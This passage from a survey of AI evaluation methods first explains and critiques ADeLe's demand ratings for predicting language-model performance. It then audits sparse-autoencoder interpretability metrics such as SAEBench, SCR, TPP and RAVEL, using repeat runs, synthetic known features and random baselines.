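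One question in the collection concerns a 58-year-old man. Its ratings suggest that it mostly tests medical knowledge.

| Level | What the question requires |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
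| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does and doesn't know |
| 0 | Forming new concepts, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

If a model had an ability of 3 in applied sciences and at least 5 in everything else, Zhou and colleagues would expect it to fail this question and would attribute the failure to its limited knowledge of applied sciences.

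The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. GPT-4o and the group still disagreed widely in some cases. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the group thought that no knowledge of applied sciences was necessary, but GPT-4o rated this demand at 4. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92.

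### From ratings to ability profiles

To estimate a model's knowledge of natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural sciences. The question about the 58-year-old man therefore counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5. They plot the share of correct answers against the level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

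For Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions met this condition for natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its measured ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its measured ability would stay at 4.3 because the share of correct answers at each level would be the same.

Repeating the calculation for each rubric gives an *ability profile* of 18 numbers. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 models:

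- OpenAI's Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1
- five of Meta's Llama models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network)
- four of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion.

Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. The models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did better on logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds. The last result is uncertain because it comes from only about 300 questions.

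One weakness of the profiles is that any ability above 5 depends partly on an assumption. The best models still got many level-5 questions right, so their curves have to continue beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by level 20 and give this invented point half the weight in the fit.

The other weakness is that their selection rule allows other demands to be equally high. If a question is rated 4 for both natural sciences and logical reasoning, a model that fails because of poor logic also gets a lower estimate for natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in their collection of questions. A different collection could therefore change a model's profile, although other models' results could not.

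### Predicting success on single questions

The researchers made predictions with a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, rather than with the profiles. They trained it to predict from a question's 19 features whether a particular model would answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, for this purpose.

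The researchers tested each predictor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out. AUC again measures how well a predictor tells successes from failures, with 0.5 for guessing. To measure calibration error, they grouped questions with similar predicted chances of success and compared each group's average prediction with the share the model got right. An error of 0.04 means the two differ by about four percentage points on average. The results are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

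| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Demand ratings | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Word embeddings | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

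On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model were equally good at telling successes from failures. On new benchmarks, the ratings did better than the fine-tuned model, and the word embeddings did slightly worse than chance. The ratings also had the lowest calibration error throughout. Calibration matters to someone who wants to use a model only when its chance of success is above, say, 90%. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors describes the gain in AUC over the fine-tuned model as modest and the gain in calibration as much larger.

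The averages don't show how much results differed between kinds of model. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand ratings fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons before answering, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, hardly better than the fine-tuned model's 0.704. Zhou and colleagues think this is because their collection has too few questions that are hard for such models. That is plausible, but the drop still matters because people now want predictions most for reasoning models.

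Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, says in its summary *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This figure appears to be the AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right. Always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed on these questions would be right 71% of the time, but would give an AUC of only 0.5.

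### What benchmarks require

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it tests. Zhou and colleagues want a benchmark to have *sensitivity*, meaning its questions cover a wide range of levels of the intended ability, and *specificity*, meaning its questions do not vary widely in how much they require of other abilities. For example, the Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its questions also place considerable demands on most of the other abilities. TimeQA is supposed to test reasoning about time, but its questions cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

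The ADeLe Team, which includes the paper's authors, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they appear to measure, based on their ratings. For each benchmark, the team took all the abilities in either group and calculated the share that were in both. The share was highest for the science benchmark SciBench, at 40%, and was 0% for nine of the benchmarks.

The zeros are a less serious problem than they appear. If every question in a benchmark required level-3 logical reasoning, the benchmark would have poor sensitivity by this standard because it wouldn't measure performance at levels 2 or 4, but a model without level-3 reasoning would still fail it.

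Demand ratings can also help reconcile conflicting claims about whether models can reason. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Most of the easy problems are rated about 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and more of the hard ones are rated 4. The model's ability lies near these levels, so its success rate should fall steeply between them. The same level of reasoning ability can therefore explain both scores.

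RIMO is a set of olympiad problems with two versions, one that asks for a number and one that asks for a proof. The ratings suggest several causes for the lower scores on proofs, which RIMO's designers took as evidence of poor mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the two versions require similar levels of reasoning, but the proofs require more verbal expression and more monitoring of one's own thinking. The proofs are also graded more strictly, because grading stops at the first mistake.

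### Abilities chosen in advance or extracted from scores

Zhou and colleagues took their list of abilities from earlier work on human, animal and machine cognition, whereas the factor models described earlier extract abilities from the correlations between scores. The ADeLe Team objects that extracting abilities this way makes them depend on which models are in the sample. If every model reads English equally well, reading English explains none of the differences in their scores, so no factor for it will appear, even though every question requires it. An ability that every model lacks will not appear as a factor either.

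Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but developers keep releasing models with new strengths. The team thinks studies of language models have found different numbers of factors (one, two or three) partly for this reason and partly because the studies used too narrow a range of tests.

One counterargument is that a few extracted factors summarise scores very well. Epoch AI's index, for example, predicts hidden benchmark scores well with a single number per model. In the post, the co-author accepts that factor analysis is the right tool for finding a small set of uncorrelated abilities. ADeLe's own dimensions also overlap a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues merged the 19 features into 11 broader ones, the AUC on new benchmarks fell only from 0.747 to 0.745.

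The ADeLe Team also argues that if models had only one to three abilities, their performance would not be so uneven. But factor models allow uneven performance, because each benchmark can have its own variation that the shared factors don't explain.

Epoch AI can estimate a model's missing score on a benchmark only if other models have already been tested on that benchmark, whereas ADeLe can make a prediction for a new question from its text and answer options alone. *PACE* (2026) instead proposes to predict some scores directly from others, using selected questions from cheap benchmarks to estimate how models will do on expensive tests of agents. This could save a developer money even if nobody knew why those questions predicted the results.

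### Do good predictions validate the abilities?

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is lower than the question's second demand. If the explanations are causal, the names on the rubrics refer to something that makes models succeed or fail. The predictive results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the predictor does nearly as well with much less information.

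| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 features | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The 16 ratings of abilities and knowledge | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most useful features | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

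The last row contains no abilities, yet on familiar tasks it provides about 70% of the full set's improvement over chance. On new benchmarks, a single difficulty rating predicts performance about as well as the fine-tuned model. The detailed ratings clearly improve the predictions, but much of their success could come from GPT-4o's overall estimates of question difficulty.

On average, the most useful feature was the rating of how much a question demands knowing what one does and doesn't know. This is odd because most of these benchmarks reward correct answers rather than admissions of uncertainty. GPT-4o may give this demand a high rating whenever a question is hard.

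Some of the researchers' checks rule out simpler explanations. GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also the most predictable model. It remained so when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, with an AUC of 0.876, so the result does not depend on GPT-4o rating questions by how hard it would find them itself. Two older classifications, one of educational goals and one of ways people use language models, predicted much worse than the ADeLe rubrics, but they are also much coarser. A comparison with equally detailed rubrics that divided up abilities differently would be more informative. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities is "not that relevant" as long as researchers then test how well they predict. If several quite different sets of abilities would predict equally well, good predictions cannot show that the abilities in one set are the real causes of performance.

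A random forest can also use any pattern in the ratings, whether or not it fits the explanation. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that stays closer to it. The formula turns the gap between each ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$ into a score between 0 and 1, and then combines the scores:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^r\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $r$ controls how much a low score pulls down the result. The full version also includes unguessability. In the four-ability example, the separate scores are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. If the weakest ability decided the outcome, the combined score would be 0.12. Of the three values of $r$ that the researchers tried, 0.25 best distinguished successes from failures, and it gives a combined score of 0.57. So in the version that predicted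 best, strong abilities partly make up for a weak one, whereas according to the explanation, one missing ability is enough to cause failure. That version's AUC was 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the random forest on familiar tasks.

Experiments would be better evidence that the explanations are right. A researcher could add the relevant medical facts to the question about the 58-year-old man, which should lower its demand for applied-science knowledge and leave most other demands unchanged. A model that had failed only because it lacked that knowledge should then succeed. If it still failed, the explanation would be wrong, even if the ratings had predicted the original failure well. Existing benchmark questions cannot separate causes as clearly because their demands tend to rise together. For example, the rating for forming new concepts correlates with some other ratings at more than 0.8.

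### Newer models

All 15 models predate March 2025, when Zhou and colleagues released the first version of their paper. The best of them, o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have since released much stronger models and agents, and that the collection has few questions hard enough to test them. The researchers propose extending the scales with a second rubric for each ability, which would rate questions already at the top level on a scale from 5 to 10. Microsoft's summary reports gains for GPT-5 on reasoning tasks, although GPT-5 is not one of the 15 models.

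Later studies have mostly used the ratings for new purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which is about measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave, uses the ratings to predict when a model will fail. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) builds ability profiles to compare what models can do with what jobs require. It tests models without tools, but companies often deploy them as agents with software that makes up for some of their weaknesses. For example, if a program keeps track of objects out of view for the model, the agent may succeed at a task that the model's own profile suggests is too hard.

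## Auditing metrics of interpretability

ADeLe's ability profiles describe a language model based on its answers. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what a model's internal activations represent. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs have many competing designs, and researchers choose between them using proxy metrics. Three papers from 2026 audit those metrics.

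### What a sparse autoencoder does

When Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, processes text, each layer produces 2,304 numbers per word or part of a word. Many researchers think that most of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the model has far more features than numbers, so it represents each feature as a direction, a particular pattern across all 2,304. Under this hypothesis, the activation $x$ at any point is the sum of the few features present there.

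An SAE approximates the activation in the same form:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of learned feature $j$, $z_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. An SAE for Gemma might have 65,000 learned features, with about 100 active at once and the rest at zero. The SAE's *encoder* calculates the $z_j$ from $x$, and its *decoder* contains the directions $d_j$. Researchers train both to keep the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small while using few active features. They then read the passages that activate each feature and label it, for example as "DNA sequences" or "legal terms".

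Researchers hope that the learned directions match the features the language model uses, but they cannot check because nobody has a list of those features. Although they can measure the reconstruction error and the number of active features exactly, an SAE can do well on both and still have the wrong features. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. Both would be active on the word "pig", which is redundant, so training favours a "mammal" feature that is active on every mammal except pigs. This problem, called *feature absorption*, makes the SAE sparser but harder to interpret.

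Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a small reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

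### The metrics in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds. Besides reconstruction, five of the metrics matter most for the audits.

*Sparse probing* starts from passages with known labels, such as biographies labelled by profession. For each label, a program finds the learned feature whose average activity differs most between passages with and without the label. It then trains a simple classifier on that feature. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new passages, averaged over 35 tasks. If an SAE has a clean feature for nurses, that feature alone should identify the nurses' biographies. The program can also use the best two or five features. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.

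*Automated interpretation* needs no labels. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 features. Ten of the 14 passages are random, so if none of those activates the feature, a model that always answers "no" would score 71%.

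*RAVEL* tests whether researchers can edit one fact without disturbing others. They take the learned features active on the word "Paris", replace some of them with the values for "Tokyo", and put the result back into the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak the language" with "French". The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving the others alone, so an edit that had no effect would score about 0.5.

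*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. A program sets the features most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

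where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier without the bias. If removing the features raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as dentists, attorneys and architects. The test sets the features most important for recognising dentists to zero and measures how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for the dentist classifier minus the average drop for the others. If the dentist classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2, the score is 0.18.

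Researchers using SCR and TPP must choose how many features to remove, and Karvonen and colleagues mostly reported results for 20. They found that Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few thousand features must give a usable reconstruction by themselves, scored best on five of the eight metrics but reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other SAEs. SCR and TPP were two of those five, so part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs depends on whether these two metrics are sound.

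### Repeat runs on one SAE

David Chanin, one of the creators of SAEBench, audited its metrics a year later in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). To test reliability, Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random choices, so any difference between the five scores is noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
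|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to a researcher who runs a metric once on each of two SAEs. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. For 95% confidence, with $s$ itself estimated from only five runs, the difference must exceed

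$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

Chanin treats removing 10 features as the standard setting. In that setting, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, more than the average score itself, for a single comparison to be meaningful. Averaging several runs would reduce this noise.

### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs of clearly different designs and scored them at 28 points during training. If training improves an SAE, a good metric should rise. Most metrics did, but TPP and SCR fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more features removed. With 10 features removed, TPP rose in all four, but SCR still fell in two, in the worse case by 0.065 per billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, or about 0.09 over the rest of that SAE's training.

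A researcher relying on these scores would conclude that the SAE was better before most of its training. This is surprising but possible, because training directly reduces reconstruction error and can make features worse, as feature absorption shows. The falling scores are a warning sign, but researchers need data with known features to tell whether the metric or the SAE is at fault.

The same experiment shows how well the metrics distinguish between SAEs. Chanin divided the spread among the four SAEs' scores by the typical fluctuation from one point in training to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and only 1.8 for automated interpretation.

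Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four, so Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance would explain, and four of these measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. On several metrics, including TPP with 10 features removed, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

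The metrics also agreed more when the SAEs differed more. Their rankings correlated at 0.44 on average for the four different designs, but at only 0.08 for the four similar variants. These averages are rough because each ranking covered only four SAEs, but capability indices also agree best about models that are far apart.

### A test with 16,384 known features

To compare metrics with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five kinds on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, each a direction. About two thirds of these features belong to trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a pig only if it is a mammal. Some features are much more common than others. Each SAE had 4,096 learned features, so it had room for only a quarter of the true ones, presumably the most common.

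Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either of two measures of how well learned features match the true ones. The first is the average of how closely learned directions align with the true directions they are paired with. The second is whether each learned feature is active at the same times as a true feature.

The metrics needed artificial versions too. For sparse probing, a label such as "nurse" became a question such as "is feature 1,347 active?" or a combination of two or three features. For TPP, four features with the same parent replaced four professions. For SCR, pairs of features from different trees replaced profession and gender. Automated interpretation and RAVEL were left out because they need real language.

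| Metric | Correlation with match in direction | Correlation with match in activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features, single feature as label | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 features, combination as label | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |

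Sparse probing did best, but it stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With a single feature as the label, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate, although their average match in direction ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At the standard setting, TPP was unrelated to how well the directions matched, and SAEs with a better match in activity tended to score lower. The correlation was 0.60 with 500 features removed, but it was higher, at 0.71, in a control experiment where Chanin calculated TPP for rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. TPP therefore seems to reflect something other than how well an SAE has isolated the features being tested.

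SCR at the standard setting correlated with the truth, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin had built the perfect SAE by hand, using the true directions and exact activities of the 4,096 most common features. One possible reason for the low ranking is that SCR always removes a fixed number of features, here ten. If a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept with a single feature, the other nine removals must take away something else, perhaps including information that the classifier needs. Removing 500 features would make this worse, which fits the change of sign in the table.

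The results also depend on how the artificial data are made. Chanin repeated the test on three variations of the data, changing how often features were active or how much their strength varied. The correlation between SCR at the standard setting and the match in direction ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so the individual figures are imprecise. Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. For SCR, the strongest reason is probably the perfect SAE's low rank.

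### A trade-off between sparsity, accuracy and mixing

A second audit starts from a theorem rather than from artificial data. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, consider three quantities that researchers would like to keep low: the average number of active features $R$, the reconstruction error $D$, and the degree to which learned features mix several concepts, $P$. If the true directions $v_\ell$ were known, the mixing of an SAE with $m$ learned features would be

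$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_j, v_\ell)\right)$$

A learned direction contributes 0 if it coincides with a true one and 0.5 if it lies halfway between two perpendicular true ones, because the squared cosine of 45 degrees is 0.5.

An SAE can reduce its error by mixing concepts that occur together into one feature. Suppose an SAE has two learned features for three concepts, "doctor", "hospital" and "football", and only one feature may be active at a time. It could have one feature for doctors and one for football, or it could replace the doctor feature with a joint feature that is active only when doctors and hospitals occur together. In a simplified model where the concepts have perpendicular directions of equal length, the joint feature removes one unit of squared error from every passage that mentions both and adds one unit to every passage that mentions only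 doctors. If 10% of passages mention both and 4% mention only doctors, the SAE with the joint feature has the smaller error, so training would favour it even though its features are less pure.

The theorem is more general. Let $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ be the smallest number of active features that any SAE can have while keeping its error within $D_0$ and its mixing within $P_0$. If $P_0$ gets stricter, $R^*$ can only rise or stay the same, because a stricter limit can rule out SAEs but cannot admit new ones.

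Mencattini and colleagues then use the theorem to test SAEBench metrics on real SAEs. They look at every pair in which SAE $i$ has no more active features and no more error than SAE $j$, and is strictly lower on at least one of the two. SAE $i$ meets stricter limits, so they expect it to have at least as much mixing. For a proxy $\hat{P}$ that is supposed to rise with mixing, the *violation rate* is the share of these pairs that it orders the other way:

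$$V = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \hat{P}_i < \hat{P}_j}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

They argue that a faithful proxy would have $V = 0$ and a random one would have $V = 0.5$. They calculated $V$ for two kinds of SAE that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma: TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, and ReLU, the original design, which penalizes activity.

| Metric | Violation rate, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU |
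|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| TPP | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| SCR | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used metric clearly passes and that automated interpretation, the most expensive one, is the worst.

#### From the best possible SAEs to trained ones

The theorem does not support this test. It describes the best SAE that could exist within given limits, whereas the test compares particular SAEs that somebody happened to train. Take two invented examples:

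| SAE | Active features | Error | True mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| B | 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A is better than B in every way, perhaps because B's training went badly. According to the theorem, some SAE within B's looser limits has mixing of 0.3 or less, and A is such an SAE. The theorem does not limit the mixing of B itself. Yet a perfect measure of mixing would rate A as less mixed than B, and the test would count this as a violation.

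A perfect measure would have $V = 0$ only if every SAE in the comparison had roughly the least mixing that its sparsity and error allow. Researchers do not train SAEs to minimise mixing, so there is no reason to expect this.

The proof uses no fact about mixing except that it is a number, so the theorem would also hold for any other quantity in place of $P$, including purity ($1 - P$). If the theorem implied a violation rate of zero for a perfect measure of mixing, it would imply the same for a perfect measure of purity. But the two measures order every pair in opposite ways, so apart from ties their violation rates add up to 1 and cannot both be zero.

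Differences in SAE size could also produce high violation rates. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with more learned features generally reconstructed better and scored higher on automated interpretation. If the pairs include SAEs of different sizes, the larger one will often have both the smaller error and the better interpretation score, and each such pair counts against the metric. Nobody can observe whether larger SAEs have purer features.

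The 0.89 for automated interpretation means that, in 89% of the pairs, the metric gave the better score to the SAE that was at least as sparse and at least as accurate. Someone who expects such an SAE to be better in other respects too would call that a success. Chanin makes nearly this assumption in the training test. With the number of active features fixed, an SAE normally has a smaller error late in training than it had earlier. By the reasoning behind the violation rate, its features should then be more mixed, and a good metric of purity should fall during training, but Chanin treats this fall as a defect.

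Either could be right in a given case. In one small simulation by Mencattini and colleagues, an SAE started with nearly pure features, and training turned them into mixtures, which reduced the error. A larger simulation with 20 concepts showed the same trade-off. Their argument that mixing can reduce the error is sound within its assumptions, but it doesn't follow that any two trained SAEs must differ in the direction the researchers expect.

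### Scores for random features

A *null baseline* is a metric's score for something known to lack the property being measured. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.79 for automated interpretation is good. Chanin provides two baselines for an SAE trained on Gemma. In one, the encoder is intact but the learned directions are shuffled, so each feature is active at the right times but has another feature's direction. In the other, all the weights are random, and only the activation threshold is adjusted to give the usual number of active features.

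| SAE | Sparse probing, five features | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretation give the shuffled SAE the same scores as the trained one because they use only the features' activity, not their directions. The random SAE's score of 0.694 for automated interpretation is close to the 71% that a judge could get by always answering "no". The trained SAE scores only about ten points higher than the random one, so most of its score is not evidence of interpretable features. SCR and TPP pass this check, even though they did badly on the artificial data. However, TPP's gap of about 0.04 is not much larger than the standard deviation of the trained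 SAE's score, 0.029.

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test by making one part of the SAE random and training the rest as usual. They did this in three ways. The first fixes the directions at random values. The second lets each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder, except for its thresholds, at random values. The table gives averages over three training runs for one kind of SAE.

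| SAE | Share of variation reconstructed | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretation, the SAE with directions kept near random scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5, because half of the test passages in this version activated the feature. Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, and that the metrics are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

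"Match" is somewhat too strong. The main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline did equally well on all of them. Across two language models and several kinds of baseline, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn until its cosine with a true feature is 0.6:

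$$0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$$

That is about 30 times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching a given true feature, but it can move a long way towards one. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a true feature. Under that limit, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64.

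Chanin's shuffled SAE suggests that the fair baseline for sparse probing and automated interpretation is the one with a random encoder, because both metrics depend only on the encoder. The SAEs with random directions have a trained encoder, so it is not surprising that they do well. The baseline with a random encoder does noticeably worse. It achieves about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing on sparse probing, and only about 30% of its features score above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

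That is still a lot for features whose activity comes from random weights. A likely reason, which Korznikov and colleagues also give, is that there are more than 73,000 features. A few will correlate with almost any label by chance, and sparse probing picks the best one.

RAVEL is harder to defend with this argument because it uses both parts of the SAE. In a later layer of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit with no effect would score about the same, so the metric cannot show whether trained features differ from random ones in that layer.

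Another baseline changes the language model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B, a small open model, and on an untrained copy with its original random weights. The untrained model's SAEs scored only slightly lower on automated interpretation, and they scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the TPP result, because the classifiers for the untrained model are less accurate. Scores on sparse probing and SCR did differ clearly between the two models.

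### What the audits have in common

The audits agree most that a small reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the true features, so other metrics are needed. Sparse probing did relatively well. It tracked the truth on artificial data, its larger version had little noise, and it had the lowest violation rate for TopK SAEs. The last result adds little, because the violation rate has problems as a measure and sparse probing's rate for ReLU SAEs was 0.71. Researchers who use sparse probing should still report how an SAE with a random encoder does on the same tasks.

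Chanin and Mencattini and colleagues disagree most about automated interpretation. Chanin lists it among the metrics to report by default, because it had little noise and rose during training, whereas Mencattini and colleagues rank it last. Neither result settles whether the metric is valid. Low noise shows only that it is reliable, and the violation rate rests on an expectation that the theorem doesn't justify. The random baselines are better evidence, and they suggest that the metric can detect a completely random SAE but has trouble with subtler faults.

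All the evidence from known features depends on the superposition hypothesis. Chanin built artificial activations as sums of a few fixed directions, as did Korznikov and colleagues, and this is the form that an SAE assumes. If a real model represents some concepts in another way, those concepts have no true direction for a learned feature to match, and success on artificial data is not evidence about them. Even if the hypothesis holds, results can depend on how common each feature is. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common and 43% when they were not. On real activations, it had no clear advantage over its random baselines.

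The metrics for real models avoid this assumption but cover few concepts. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP require labelled passages, and RAVEL requires facts about cities or Nobel laureates. These metrics cover a small fraction of the tens of thousands of features that an SAE learns. Automated interpretation can sample from all the features, but a feature can have a clear description even if the language model doesn't use it.

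The audits are therefore better for rejecting metrics than for approving them, much as Regnault's comparisons were for thermometers. The perfect SAE ranks low on SCR, which is enough to disqualify the metric in its present form, whatever real models are like. No similar result could show that sparse probing finds the true features of Gemma. Good scores for random features also don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing real, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the metrics rather than SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train the three partly random versions alongside it, with the same data and several training runs, and report the gap on each metric separately.

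## Where the data fit several answers equally well

Chanin's test with 16,384 known features had an answer key, because Chanin had built the data. Real activations and real benchmark scores come without one, and sometimes several different answers fit them equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data, under the stated assumptions, single out one value of it. In symbols, if $P_\theta$ is the distribution of data to expect when the unknown quantity is $\theta$, then $\theta$ is identifiable if

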